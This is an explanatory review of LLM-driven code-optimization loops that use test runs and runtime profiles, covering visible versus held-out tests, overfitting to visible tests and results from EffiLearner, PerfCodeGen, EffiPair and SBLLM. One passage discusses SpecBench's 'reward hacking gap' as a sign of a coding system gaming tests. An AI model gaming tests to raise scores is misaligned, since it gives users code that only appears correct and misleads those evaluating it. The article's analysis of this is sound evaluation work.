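# Refining code for speed with execution feedback, and overfitting to the visible tests

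## What the loop does and what its tests can show

Program optimization means changing a program so that it runs faster or uses less memory while its answers stay the same. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do part of this automatically. Programmers have traditionally done the rest by hand, by choosing a better algorithm or removing a repeated calculation. Large language models, which produce text or code in response to a prompt, can now attempt this manual work too. *Language Models for Code Optimization* (Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of such attempts. The most common complaint was that a single optimization step achieves too little (18 studies), followed by the difficulty of balancing correctness against efficiency (15 studies).

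A refinement loop addresses the first complaint by repeatedly running a program, returning the results to a language model and asking for a revised program. Each version is called a candidate. The loop can start from a slow program that already works or from only a problem statement, in which case the model writes the first candidate. The complaint about correctness is harder to address, because the loop usually has only a handful of tests to check whether a faster candidate still gives the right answers.

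The standard example in this literature adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. A slow program adds them one at a time, and a fast one computes n(n+1)/2 directly. Gong and colleagues print both programs in Python, and the two agree whenever n is zero or more. When n is −3, however, the slow program returns 0 and the fast one returns 3. Hardly anyone would call that a bug, since "the sum from 1 to −3" has no obvious meaning. Saying that two programs give "the same answers" therefore means that they agree on the inputs they are supposed to accept, and tests sample only a few of those.

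### From self-criticism to test runs

These loops derive from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which ran no code while it revised. The same model wrote a draft, commented on it, and rewrote it in light of the comments. The prompt included all earlier drafts and comments, the cycle ran at most four times, and the last draft was the output. Given the slow summing program, the model commented that the code used brute force and that the formula would be better, then rewrote the program to use the formula.

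On a set of code-optimization tasks, this raised the share of programs that GPT-4 optimized from 27.3% to 36.0%. ChatGPT gained less, from 23.9% to 27.5%. Most of that gain depended on the comments, since rewriting without them reached only 24.8%. But the model wrote its comments without running the programs, so it was guessing about what was slow or broken. Madaan and colleagues checked 35 code-optimization and mathematics failures by hand and traced 61% to a comment that proposed an unsuitable fix and another 33% to a comment that put the error in the wrong place.

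Later methods therefore put real execution results into the prompt. *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) compared the model's own comments on its code with a plain report of whether each test passed, how long it took and how much memory it used.

### One round, step by step

In *Green Code or Costly Code*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) ran an existing loop, EffiLearner, on the benchmark EffiBench, a fixed set of 1,000 programming exercises used to compare systems. The model first writes a candidate program from the task description. The loop then runs the program on a set of "open" tests and records two runtime profiles, one showing how much time each line took and the other how much memory it used.

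Timings vary from run to run, so Emami and colleagues repeated each measurement 60 times and averaged the results. They waited 15 seconds between runs and started a run only when processor usage was below 50% and the processor's temperature was between 50 and 60 °C.

Next the loop builds a prompt from the candidate, its profiles, the task description and the open tests. The model returns a revised program, which the loop runs on the same open tests. If the revised program passes, it replaces the current candidate for the next round. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers then run the result on "private" tests that the loop never used.

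In this loop, the acceptance rule (the condition for replacing a candidate) depends entirely on the open tests. Those tests also supply the profiles and appear in the prompt, so one small set of inputs is used to show the model what is slow and what a right answer looks like, and to decide whether to keep its code. *HintPilot* (2026) describes a similar loop. The model proposes five sets of compiler hints (annotations that suggest how to translate the code), and the loop compiles and times each version on test cases. A program goes on to the official test suite only if it passes those cases and runs measurably faster.

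### Tests and scores

A test consists of an input and an expected output. The expected output normally comes from a reference program, either the original slow program or another trusted one. Visible tests are the fixed tests whose results the loop uses to revise or select candidates. Held-out tests belong to the same task, but the loop never uses them. Researchers also call the two sets public and private, open and private, or validation and held-out. The visible set tends to be smaller. In the benchmark of Waghjale and colleagues, a problem has on average 3.1 visible tests and 17.3 held-out tests.

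Tests can be wrong. Emami and colleagues found defects in 122 of the 1,000 EffiBench problems, all of them in the tests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated, rather than in the reference programs. Some tests had incorrect expected values, and others required one ordering where any ordering was right. When a program fails a test, someone therefore still has to check whether the program or the test is wrong.

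Passing every test does not prove that a faster program is equivalent to the original. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) count a program as correct, and as at least functionally equivalent to the original, when it passes all their tests. *ECO* (2025) uses the same standard, with ten tests per program. But the summing example from Shypula and colleagues, written in C++, shows how two programs can pass the same tests and still differ. With ordinary 32-bit integers, the product n(n+1) in the faster program becomes too large to store once n reaches 46,341, although the sum itself fits up to n = 65,535. Within that range, the slow loop gives the right answer and the fast formula doesn't. A contest problem may well cap n far below this range, which would make the difference harmless, but a test suite without a large n could not reveal it either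 way.

Speedup is the running time of the original program divided by that of the new one on the same inputs. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 2 has a speedup of 5. Shypula and colleagues and *ECO* both count an incorrect or slower program as 1.0, because the user can always keep the original. This is sensible, but it makes averages easy to misread, since a high average can hide many failures. A method that speeds up two of four programs by 10× and breaks the other two still averages 5.5×.

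Measured speedups are also noisy. When Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs on real hardware, the average "speedup" was 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. So they switched to a simulated processor, on which the same program always takes the same time.

Correctness is usually scored by pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single returned program passes all the tests used for grading. A program that fails one test in twenty therefore counts the same as one that crashes immediately.

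### A worked example

Take the task of finding a number in a list and returning its position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. The original program is a linear search, which checks each element from the left. The model proposes a binary search, which looks at the middle element and then discards the half that cannot contain the target:

```python
def find_slow(items, target):
    for pos, value in enumerate(items):
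        if value == target:
            return pos
    return -1

def find_fast(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

Suppose there are three visible tests: find 5 in [1, 3, 5], find 4 in [2, 4, 6, 8], and find 4 in [1, 3, 5]. Both programs return 2, 1 and −1. The loop accepts the new program, which is much faster on long lists because it checks at most 20 elements in a sorted list of a million.

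Suppose a held-out test searches for 5 in [5, 1, 3]. The middle element is 1, which is less than 5, so the program discards the left half, where the 5 is. It then checks 3, which is also less than 5, and no elements remain. It returns −1, but the correct answer is 0. Every list in the visible tests happened to be sorted, and the new program is reliable only on sorted lists.

A test on an unsorted list can still miss the error. On this same list, the binary search finds 1 and 3 correctly and fails only when searching for 5. The two searches can also give different results on a sorted list with duplicates. In [2, 2, 2], the linear search for 2 returns position 0 and the binary search returns position 1.

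Whether this counts against the new program depends on the task. If the task specifies sorted lists without repeats, [5, 1, 3] is an unfair test. If it specifies only "a list", the program is wrong and the visible tests were too few to show it. Waghjale and colleagues open with the same replacement, but their list is sorted, so a properly written binary search is a legitimate improvement.

### Overfitting and ordinary breakage

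Test overfitting occurs when a program passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests of the same task. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. In a refinement loop, the program overfits rather than the model, which is not retrained.

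The overfitting rate is the share of programs passing the visible tests that then fail the held-out tests. In one experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, on repairs to existing software, 229 programs passed the visible tests and 50 of these failed the held-out tests, a rate of 21.8%. A model had written the visible tests, and poor tests may have caused some of the failures, but the study did not separate those failures from the rest.

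A program that also fails the visible tests is broken rather than overfitted to them. Waghjale and colleagues illustrate "spurious optimization" with a faulty rewrite of this kind, which runs quickly but fails every test. Any acceptance rule that requires the visible tests to pass would reject it.

This matters for reading results, because many studies report only how pass@1 on the held-out tests changes. Imagine a loop working on 100 tasks, where every program that passes the held-out tests also passes the visible ones. Held-out pass@1 falls from 70% to 50%. These invented numbers show two ways in which that could happen:

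| | Pass visible tests | Pass held-out tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 75 | 70 | 5/75 = 7% |
| After, mostly breakage | 52 | 50 | 2/52 = 4% |
| After, mostly overfitting | 75 | 50 | 25/75 = 33% |

Pass@1 falls by the same amount in both cases. In the breakage case, the overfitting rate went down, and a stricter acceptance rule would have prevented most of the damage. The same rule would not have helped in the overfitting case, because all 25 bad programs pass every check the loop can run. Readers need the visible-test column to tell the two cases apart, so the falls in held-out pass@1 that Waghjale and colleagues report for their loops should be interpreted with the same caution.

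A related measure is the visible-to-held-out gap, the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. It can also be calculated for a single program. For example, the binary search could be run on four held-out tests: searching for 5 in [5, 1, 3], 1 in [5, 1, 3], 2 in [2, 2, 2] and 7 in [1, 3, 5, 7]. It passes all the visible tests but only the second and fourth held-out tests, so its gap is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

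Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the gap the same way and call it the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for, and they treat any positive gap as a sign that the coding system has gamed the tests. That seems too strong. The binary search has a large gap, but a programmer who had seen only sorted lists could have written it in good faith. Some of the gap in their benchmark may also reflect harder tests, because the visible tests check features one at a time and the held-out tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues take care that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the written specification and that a reference program passes both sets. This makes the tests fair, but it doesn't establish why a program fails them. A gap of zero doesn't show that a program works either, because a program that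 fails every test in both sets also has a gap of zero.

### Right answers, lost speed

A candidate can also return correct answers on every input and still fail to speed up a user's program, because its speedup was specific to the inputs the loop timed. No correctness test could catch this. For example, suppose the two search programs run on a sorted list of a million different numbers. If the target is the last element, the linear search makes a million checks and the binary search makes at most 20. If the target is the first element, the linear search makes one check and the binary search makes 19. A loop that timed only targets near the end would report a large speedup from switching to binary search, but the switch would slow down the program of a user whose targets are mostly near the front.

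Detecting overfitting requires separate timing inputs, or workloads. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) sets 498 optimization tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. It checks correctness with each library's own tests and measures speed on a workload written for the purpose. Ma and colleagues observed that models tend to make small, input-specific edits where experts make structural changes. *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025), which concerns code for graphics processors, also raises the possibility that programs had overfitted to their input after many iterations of search.

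Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, object that a single workload per task, as in Ma and colleagues, cannot show whether a speedup carries over to other inputs. They consider an average over mixed inputs little better, because it can hide a slowdown at one size. In their 102 tasks, they time each program over a grid of input sizes, data properties and function options, with six combinations for the median task. Six combinations cover very few of the inputs that users give a library like pandas, but they are enough to reveal a program that is fast at one size and slow at the next.

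## Turning test runs and runtime profiles into feedback for the model

Each run gives a refinement loop the result of every visible test, any error messages, the running time and, if the loop uses a profiler, a runtime profile. The loop's designer decides how much of this to include in the next prompt. The total running time shows whether the last revision made the code faster, but not which part of the code to change. EffiLearner therefore adds the resources used by each line, PerfCodeGen adds the test that took longest, and EffiPair adds a second program that solves the same task more slowly.

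### Reading a line profile

The following function counts the different names in a list, leaving out any that appear on a list of banned names:

```python
def count_allowed(names, banned):
    blocked = set(banned)
    seen = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in blocked:
            if name not in seen:
                seen.append(name)
    return len(seen)
```

The profile below shows how often each line ran and how long it took in total. The figures are invented. They assume 1,000 banned names and an input whose names are all different and all allowed.

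| Line | Runs, 10,000 names | Time, 10,000 names | Time, 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `blocked = set(banned)` | 1 | 0.02 ms | 0.0200 ms |
| `seen = []` | 1 | under 0.01 ms | under 0.0001 ms |
| `for name in names:` | 10,001 | 1 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| `if name not in blocked:` | 10,000 | 1 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| `if name not in seen:` | 10,000 | 1,000 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| `seen.append(name)` | 10,000 | 1 ms | 0.0005 ms |
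| `return len(seen)` | 1 | under 0.01 ms | under 0.0001 ms |

With 10,000 names, almost all the time goes on `if name not in seen`. Because `seen` is a list, Python compares each new name with the stored names one by one, which adds up to about 50 million comparisons. The obvious revision is to make `seen` a set, with `seen = set()` and `seen.add(name)`. Python can look up a name in a set without going through the others, so the whole function would take about 4 milliseconds instead of a second.

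If the visible tests contain only four names, the slow line makes just six comparisons, and converting the banned names into a set takes about 90% of the time. A model relying on this profile would move the conversion outside the function so that it happens only once. That would make the tests about ten times faster, but on 10,000 names it would save 0.02 milliseconds out of a second.

Both profiles are accurate. They differ because the conversion time depends only on the number of banned names, while the time spent searching `seen` grows with the square of the number of names. A capable model may identify the slow search from the code alone, but if the visible inputs are small, the profile doesn't help and may lead it to work on the wrong line.

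### EffiLearner: the cost of each line

*EFFI-LEARNER* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the loop that Emami and colleagues later used for their energy measurements. Its profiles add up each line's time and memory across all the visible tests, so one large test can dominate the totals. The prompt includes the program, its profiles, a test case and an instruction to make sure the revised program still passes that test. The main results come from five rounds of the loop.

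In one of their examples, every number in a list appears twice except one, and the program has to find the exception. The first draft counted how often each number occurred, scanning the whole list again each time. The line doing the counting took 30,861 of the 31,233 microseconds in the profile. The final version combined all the numbers with an "exclusive or" operation, in which equal pairs cancel out, and took 113 microseconds. Besides the profile, the model could also draw on the task description, which asked for a solution whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

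Huang and colleagues tested whether the profiles helped by replacing them with less detailed feedback. CodeLlama-70B's programs initially took 0.52 seconds on average, but slowed to 0.79 seconds when the model was told only to optimize them. Adding the total time and memory use to the prompt made no difference. With line-by-line profiles of time and memory, the average fell to 0.47 seconds. Waghjale and colleagues made a similar comparison with more attention to correctness.

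For GPT-3.5, the advantage in speed was smaller. The average run time of its code fell from 0.36 seconds to 0.30 with totals only and to 0.28 with both profiles. Either profile alone did worse than totals only. The profiles mattered much more for memory. Total memory use, which adds up the memory occupied over the whole run, was about 16 times higher with totals only than with both profiles.

Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The average running time of GPT-3.5's code after each of the five rounds was 0.33, 0.31, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.28 seconds. CodeLlama-70B's code reached 0.48 seconds after one round and 0.47 after three, then stopped improving. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

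Huang and colleagues graded the final EffiBench solutions on held-out tests. For HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, they used the original tests in the loop and the larger EvalPlus test sets for grading. Pass@1 on EffiBench fell by at most 0.5 percentage points for the 16 open models in their correctness table. They attribute the drop to edge cases missing from the visible tests and consider it worthwhile given the gains in speed.

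A loss of half a point can be large for a model that solves few problems to begin with. StarCoder2-15B solved seven of the 1,000 problems (0.7%) before the loop and four (0.4%) afterwards. The paper's most striking result, an 87.1% reduction in running time, also comes from this model. That figure is an average over at most four problems, because the efficiency averages include only problems for which both the first and the last version pass the held-out tests.

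### PerfCodeGen: the slowest test

EffiLearner measures efficiency only for programs that were correct at the start. Peng, Gotmare and colleagues (2024), in *PerfCodeGen*, try to repair the wrong ones first, so that there are more correct programs to speed up. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model writes 1, 8 or 20 candidates from the task description, and the loop runs them on the tests.
2. For each candidate that fails, the loop shows the model a failing test and the error message. The model explains the failure and proposes a plan, then rewrites the program. It gets one attempt.
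3. The model rewrites each correct candidate to run faster, without any timing information.
4. If the rewrite still passes, the loop times it on each test separately. It gives the model the test that took longest and asks for another rewrite.
5. The loop returns the fastest of these final rewrites that passes every test. If none passes, it returns the fastest correct program from before the speed rewrites.

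The slowest test shows the model what kind of input makes the code slow, but not which line is responsible. In the name-counting function, a slow test with 10,000 names would strongly suggest that repeated searches are the problem, but the slowest test wouldn't suggest this if every test had only four names. This is a limitation on MBPP, where Peng and colleagues had an average of three tests per problem.

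A problem counted as optimized if the model's fastest correct program was at least 10% faster than the benchmark's reference program. With eight candidates per problem, GPT-4 optimized 39.3% of HumanEval problems without the loop and 46.6% with it. On MBPP, the share rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. On APPS, it rose from 1.1% to 2.0%. APPS problems are much harder, and the model's programs were compared with the fastest of many reference programs. Part of the improvement came from the repair stage rather than the timing feedback, because the loop also raised the share of HumanEval problems GPT-4 solved from 89.0% to 94.5%.

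To isolate the effect of the feedback, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same repair stage and varied what followed. On HumanEval, the model optimized 19.1% of problems when simply asked for a faster program, 21.6% when told whether its first rewrite was faster or slower, and 22.2% when shown the slowest test. The last two results differ by about one problem out of 164. On MBPP, the model reached 47.2% when shown the slowest test and 46.3% when asked, without any measurements, to work out how the program's running time grows with input size. These results are weak evidence that the slowest test is especially useful feedback.

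PerfCodeGen has no held-out tests. It uses the same tests to guide repairs, identify slow inputs, select the final program and grade it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against comparing their correctness scores with those of methods that reserve the tests for grading. GPT-4's 94.5% is therefore a pass rate on visible tests and would not reveal any overfitting to them.

### EffiPair: a faster program beside a slower one

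A profile can locate a slow line without suggesting a replacement. Hajizadeh and Jana (2026), in *EFFIPAIR*, try to fill this gap by showing the model two correct programs with similar structures but different speeds. The few differences between them should suggest what makes one faster.

The loop starts with three drafts and runs them on the visible tests. It takes the fastest correct draft and looks for a similar partner, comparing the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of their code. For each program it counts 132 types of tree element, such as loops and comparisons, and treats the counts as a vector. The similarity of programs with vectors *a* and *b* is

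cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which equals 1 when the types occur in the same proportions. From the correct programs that score at least 0.85, the loop picks the slowest. The measure is crude, because it ignores how the elements are arranged, and two different algorithms could score highly.

The prompt contains both programs and a short profile of each, which lists the function's own share of the running time and up to five of its most expensive calls. It tells the model to prioritize correctness over efficiency. Hajizadeh and Jana leave the tests out of the prompt to reduce overfitting, although the tests still determine which programs the loop treats as correct. The revised program joins the pool, and the loop chooses a new pair for its second and last round. When fewer than two drafts are correct, the loop includes a failing program with a description of its failure.

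The worked example counts the possible attendance records over a number of days, with fewer than two absences and no three late days in a row. Of the three drafts, one listed every combination of days and timed out. The other two kept six running totals, one for each combination of absences so far and current run of late days. One of these stored the totals for every day and took 1,255 milliseconds, while the other stored only two days' worth and took 900. In the first round, the model kept the two-day version but replaced its inner loops with separate updates, cutting the time to 562 milliseconds. In the second, it replaced the lists with six plain variables and reached 100 milliseconds.

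Neither original program contained these changes. Comparing the two may have led the model to focus on how the totals were stored, but the model might have found the same improvements if given only the faster program.

Hajizadeh and Jana tested EffiPair on three sets of Python exercises, each with its own efficiency score. EvalPerf compares a program with reference solutions of different speeds. Mercury's score is based on where the program's running time *t* falls between those of the fastest and slowest reference solutions, (*t*max − *t*) / (*t*max − *t*min). ENAMEL uses the worst running time at several levels of difficulty, and a score above 100 means the program beats an expert's. The table gives these scores, and higher is better. "One draft" is a single program from a plain prompt. EffiLearner ran for five rounds.

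| Benchmark | Model | One draft | EffiLearner | EffiPair, best of three drafts | EffiPair, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPerf | GPT-4o mini | 75.50 | 74.34 | 83.58 | 84.25 |
| EvalPerf | GPT-5 mini | 79.56 | 82.92 | 85.42 | 85.95 |
| EvalPerf | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 81.48 | 85.79 | 87.59 | 89.50 |
| Mercury | GPT-4o mini | 81.06 | 82.84 | 86.32 | 86.62 |
| Mercury | GPT-5 mini | 89.78 | 91.40 | 91.33 | 92.32 |
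| Mercury | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 89.17 | 92.44 | 92.57 | 94.24 |
| ENAMEL | GPT-4o mini | 49.78 | 54.80 | 57.50 | 59.71 |
| ENAMEL | GPT-5 mini | 56.19 | 70.35 | 69.74 | 72.47 |
| ENAMEL | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 56.38 | 73.06 | 71.16 | 77.58 |

EffiPair also scored higher than the other published methods in all nine comparisons, but much of its lead came before any refinement. In six of the nine, picking the fastest of three drafts already scored higher than five rounds of EffiLearner. The two rounds of refinement then added between 0.3 and 6.4 points. EffiPair's scores are averages over three runs, whereas each of the other methods ran once.

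Pass@1 never fell between the best draft and the second round, but only EvalPerf is a demanding check of this. On Mercury, a correct solution was unlikely to be lost, because the loop keeps its earlier candidates and selects programs using the same tests that are used for grading. On ENAMEL, the loop uses 16 of the 20 grading tests. On EvalPerf, the loop uses an average of 3.9 inputs per task, while the grading uses 285. Pass@1 there rose for GPT-4o mini (from 88.1% to 89.0%) and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (from 89.0% to 91.5%), and stayed the same for GPT-5 mini.

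The same experiments give more recent results for EffiLearner. It made its first drafts more efficient in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest gain was with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on ENAMEL, where the efficiency score rose from 58.70 to 73.06. But on EvalPerf, pass@1 fell by about 2.5 points for both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and rose by 0.85 points for GPT-5 mini.

Hajizadeh and Jana also measured how much the paired program adds to an ordinary profile. They ran this comparison on ENAMEL, starting each time from the same three drafts:

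| Model | Best of three drafts | One program, no profile | One program with profile | EffiPair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 71.52 | 75.11 | 79.09 | 80.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.70 | 84.81 | 90.05 | 90.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.91 | 70.75 | 75.18 | 75.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.38 | 70.64 | 72.79 | 73.93 |

Adding the profile raised scores by 2.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the slower program raised them by another 0.2 to 1.2. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash had a second gain larger than the margins of variation reported for both scores. So current models benefit from execution feedback, but the evidence for also showing them a slower program is weak.

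It is even weaker on larger software. On 125 tasks from SWE-Perf, where the goal is to speed up real Python projects, the average gain was 1.24% with a paired program and 1.19% with a profile alone. Choosing the best draft without refining it gave 1.21%.

### Getting a reliable time

All these methods depend on timings, and a program's running time changes when other software competes for the processor or the processor slows down to avoid overheating. Averaging reduces the random part of the error. If individual timings typically vary by 10% and are independent, the average of *n* timings varies by about 10%/√*n*, which is 3.2% for ten timings and 1.3% for the 60 that Emami and colleagues used.

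Averaging can't remove a systematic error, such as one caused by a processor getting hotter with every run, so Emami and colleagues used 15-second pauses and limits on temperature and processor usage. For the energy measurements, they also kept Python running between repetitions so that the energy used to start it did not obscure the differences between short programs.

Timing programs this carefully is slow, because sixty pauses of 15 seconds add up to 15 minutes per program. Emami and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model and settings on 1,000 problems each, so the pauses for the final programs alone would take more than a year if the programs ran one after another. The whole study took about 30 days, so either many programs ran at the same time, which could disturb the timings, or not all of them went through the full procedure.

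Other studies use procedures that take less compute. Peng and colleagues run each test 12 times, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the remaining ten. Hajizadeh and Jana use one set of timings to choose the fastest candidate, then time it again for the reported score. The second measurement matters because the candidate that ranks first in a noisy comparison often does so by chance. If three equally fast programs record 95, 100 and 105 milliseconds, the loop will pick the first and appear to have cut runtime by 5%.

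Profilers also slow down the program they measure. In the attendance example, the faster draft took 728 milliseconds normally and 900 under the profiler. A profile is useful for finding slow code, but speedups should be measured in separate runs without the profiler.

Even a carefully measured speedup may not reappear on another machine. Before running their SWE-Perf experiment, Hajizadeh and Jana timed the human experts' optimizations again. On eight of the 140 tasks, they measured no gain in any of three attempts, although the benchmark had recorded gains of 2.9% to 20.8%.

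### What five rounds cost and gain

Emami and colleagues ran EffiLearner for five rounds with 11 open models and compared the first draft with the final version. They did not report each round separately, so their results cannot show when the loop should have stopped. With the default settings, the average running time fell for every model, but by less than 5% for eight of them. Nemotron-Nano had the largest reduction, 29.0%, and its first drafts were also the slowest compared with the human-written reference programs.

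The energy results were worse. In 24 of the 44 combinations of model and settings, the final programs used more energy than the model's own first drafts. In 42 of the 44, they used 4% to 886% more than the reference programs. Emami and colleagues attribute much of this to the acceptance rule, which does not check energy use.

That can't be the whole explanation, because with the default settings seven models produced final programs that were faster on average than the references but used more energy. The averages for time and energy may cover different sets of programs. EffiLearner's original evaluation included only correct programs in its efficiency figures, while incorrect ones could have raised the energy average here.

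Generating the programs also used energy, between 1.27 megajoules (Ministral-3B) and 8.58 megajoules (Qwen3.5-27B) for the first drafts and five rounds together, across all 1,000 problems with the default settings. Halving the maximum output length reduced this by up to 69%, but sometimes cut programs short. GLM-4.7-Flash saved the most energy, but its pass@1 fell from 25.0% to 9.3%. Qwen3.5-27B saved 13%, and its pass@1 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. It is unclear which tests these pass@1 figures refer to, because Emami and colleagues say the final grading uses held-out tests but define the reported pass rate on the visible ones.

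To find out when the loop pays for itself, they divide the energy it used by the energy saved each time a program runs:

*N* = *E*(loop) / (*E*(reference) − *E*(optimized)).

Only two combinations saved any energy compared with the reference programs. Qwen3.5-9B, with more random sampling of its output, used 2.21 megajoules in the loop for all 1,000 problems, or 2,210 joules per problem. Running one of its programs once saved 0.65 joules, so each program would have to run about 3,400 times to recover the energy used in the loop. Emami and colleagues report 3.4 million runs per problem, but that figure divides the energy for all 1,000 problems by the saving from one run of one program.

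The same correction reduces the other threshold, for Nemotron-Cascade with the shorter output limit, from 64 million runs to about 64,000 per program. But with that limit, the model solved only 4.8% of the problems. For the remaining 42 combinations, no number of runs would recover the energy, because the optimized programs use more energy per run than the reference programs.

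## Deciding which candidate to keep

Feedback influences what the model writes next, but the acceptance rule determines whether the new program is kept. This creates selection pressure because higher-scoring programs are more likely to become the basis for later ones. A good score usually means passing the visible tests and running quickly. Anything that improves the score tends to build up over the rounds, including lucky timings and shortcuts that work only on the tested inputs.

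### Three acceptance rules

The simplest loop always continues from the newest candidate:

```
current = first draft
for each round:
    feedback = run(current, visible tests)
    current = revise(current, feedback)
return current
```

Self-Refine, which gets its feedback from the model rather than from test runs, returns the last revision. If that revision breaks the program, the user gets a broken program, even if an earlier draft worked.

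A stricter loop replaces the current candidate only with a passing program that is faster:

```
best = a program that passes the visible tests
for each round:
    new = revise(best, run(best, visible tests))
    if new passes the visible tests and time(new) < time(best):
        best = new
return best
```

Small differences in the rule for accepting a revision matter, and published descriptions of the rule sometimes disagree. Emami and colleagues write that EffiLearner accepts any revision that passes the open tests, while Hajizadeh and Jana write that it accepts a revision only if it runs and lowers total memory use.

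Other loops keep a population, or pool, of candidates and draw one or more "parents" from it in each round:

```
pool = several drafts
for each round:
    parents = choose(pool)
    new = revise or combine(parents)
    pool = trim(pool + new)
return the fastest program in pool that passes the visible tests
```

If every visible test used a long sorted list, the binary search that works only on sorted lists would pass them all. The loop that follows the newest candidate might later replace it with a better or worse program. The strict loop would keep it and reject any slower program, even one that handled unsorted lists correctly. A pool could also hold a correct linear search, but the loop would still return the binary search because it is the fastest program that passes.

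### SBLLM: three survivors per round

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization*, developed a population-based loop called SBLLM. It starts with several rewrites of a slow program, produced by an existing prompting method, and then runs up to four rounds:

1. The loop runs every rewrite on the public tests and sorts the rewrites by speedup.
2. It chooses three representatives. It takes the fastest passing programs first, but skips any that have the same structure as one it has already chosen. If fewer than three qualify, it adds failing programs, starting with those most similar to the other failures, so that the model can avoid repeating their errors.
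3. It retrieves two examples of human optimizations from a library.
4. It gives the model the slow program, the three representatives with their performance, and the two examples, and asks for a better program.
5. The new programs and the three representatives form the next pool. The loop discards the rest.

The fastest passing program always ranks first, so it always carries over to the next round. The structure check preserves variety in the other two places. If the representatives stay the same for two rounds and include a correct optimization, the loop stops early.

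Each library entry records the lines a programmer removed and added to make a program faster. The loop compares entries with the current task using BM25, a standard measure of word overlap. Let *a* be the similarity between the slow program in the entry and the slow program in the task, and let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be the similarities between the entry's edit and the edits in the three representatives. The loop picks one entry with a high value of

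*a* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃,

which shows an edit like those the model has already tried. For the other entry it reverses the *b* terms, so that it finds a similar slow program with an unfamiliar edit.

In one example, the model used the sieve of Eratosthenes to find prime numbers but started from an empty list, which caused an indexing error. The similar edit showed how to create the list at full length. In another, a C++ program shortened a string by deleting characters one at a time. The representative had improved a different loop, and the unfamiliar edit showed how to cut the string in one operation.

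The prompt asks the model to analyze the existing versions, look for missed opportunities, and write a new program. Gao and colleagues call the first two steps crossover and mutation, after the operations in evolutionary algorithms. One of their examples starts with a C++ loop that runs ten million times to record the remainders when multiples of A are divided by B. One rewrite runs the loop only B times, which is enough because the remainders then repeat. Another stops as soon as it finds the target remainder. The next round combines the two changes.

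Another example from Gao and colleagues appears to contain an error. The original program reads submissions to a programming contest and counts the solved problems and the wrong attempts before each solution. If a problem has two wrong attempts and then a correct one, the original adds two to the count of wrong attempts. The final rewrite, which they present as a further improvement, adds one, because it stores only whether there was a wrong attempt. As printed, it would still pass any test in which no solved problem had more than one wrong attempt. They print shortened versions of the programs, so the full code may differ.

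### What SBLLM's selection achieved

Gao and colleagues tested SBLLM on 986 Python and 994 C++ programs from PIE, Shypula and colleagues' dataset of contest submissions. The loop used an average of 2.8 public tests per problem, taken from the examples in the problem descriptions, and grading used an average of 95.9 private tests. The table shows the percentage of programs for which the method's first choice was correct and at least 10% faster than the original. "Step by step" is a prompt to explain the optimization before writing the program.

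| Model | Python, step by step | Python, SBLLM | C++, step by step | C++, SBLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 4.67 | 7.00 | 0.23 | 2.62 |
| Gemini Pro | 12.68 | 26.47 | 1.37 | 4.90 |
| ChatGPT | 27.89 | 34.58 | 3.08 | 5.93 |
| GPT-4 | 32.65 | 41.84 | 5.56 | 5.49 |

The C++ gains are smaller partly because the compiler had already optimized both versions. The GPT-4 results cover only a tenth of the programs, so GPT-4's nine-point lead on Python amounts to about nine programs. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 209.59%" is the average ratio of old to new running time, which means a 2.1× speedup. That figure comes from considering GPT-4's five best Python programs rather than its first choice.

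SBLLM had an advantage in choosing that first program because it ranked candidates by their test results, while the other methods ranked them by the model's own probabilities. When Gao and colleagues considered five programs from each method, ChatGPT optimized 38.44% of the Python tasks with SBLLM and 38.34% with the step-by-step prompt. So with ChatGPT, SBLLM found a faster program for hardly any more tasks, but it was better at picking that program out, and its programs were faster on average (1.82× against 1.65×). The search itself helped Gemini Pro more, raising the share of tasks it optimized from 20.69% with the step-by-step prompt to 28.40% with SBLLM.

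Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the loop one at a time, using ChatGPT. These results are again for the first choice:

| Version | Python optimized (%) | Python speedup | C++ optimized (%) | C++ speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SBLLM | 34.58 | 1.75× | 5.93 | 1.21× |
| Selection by speed alone | 23.65 | 1.56× | 3.88 | 1.11× |
| No similar edit | 32.49 | 1.66× | 4.57 | 1.17× |
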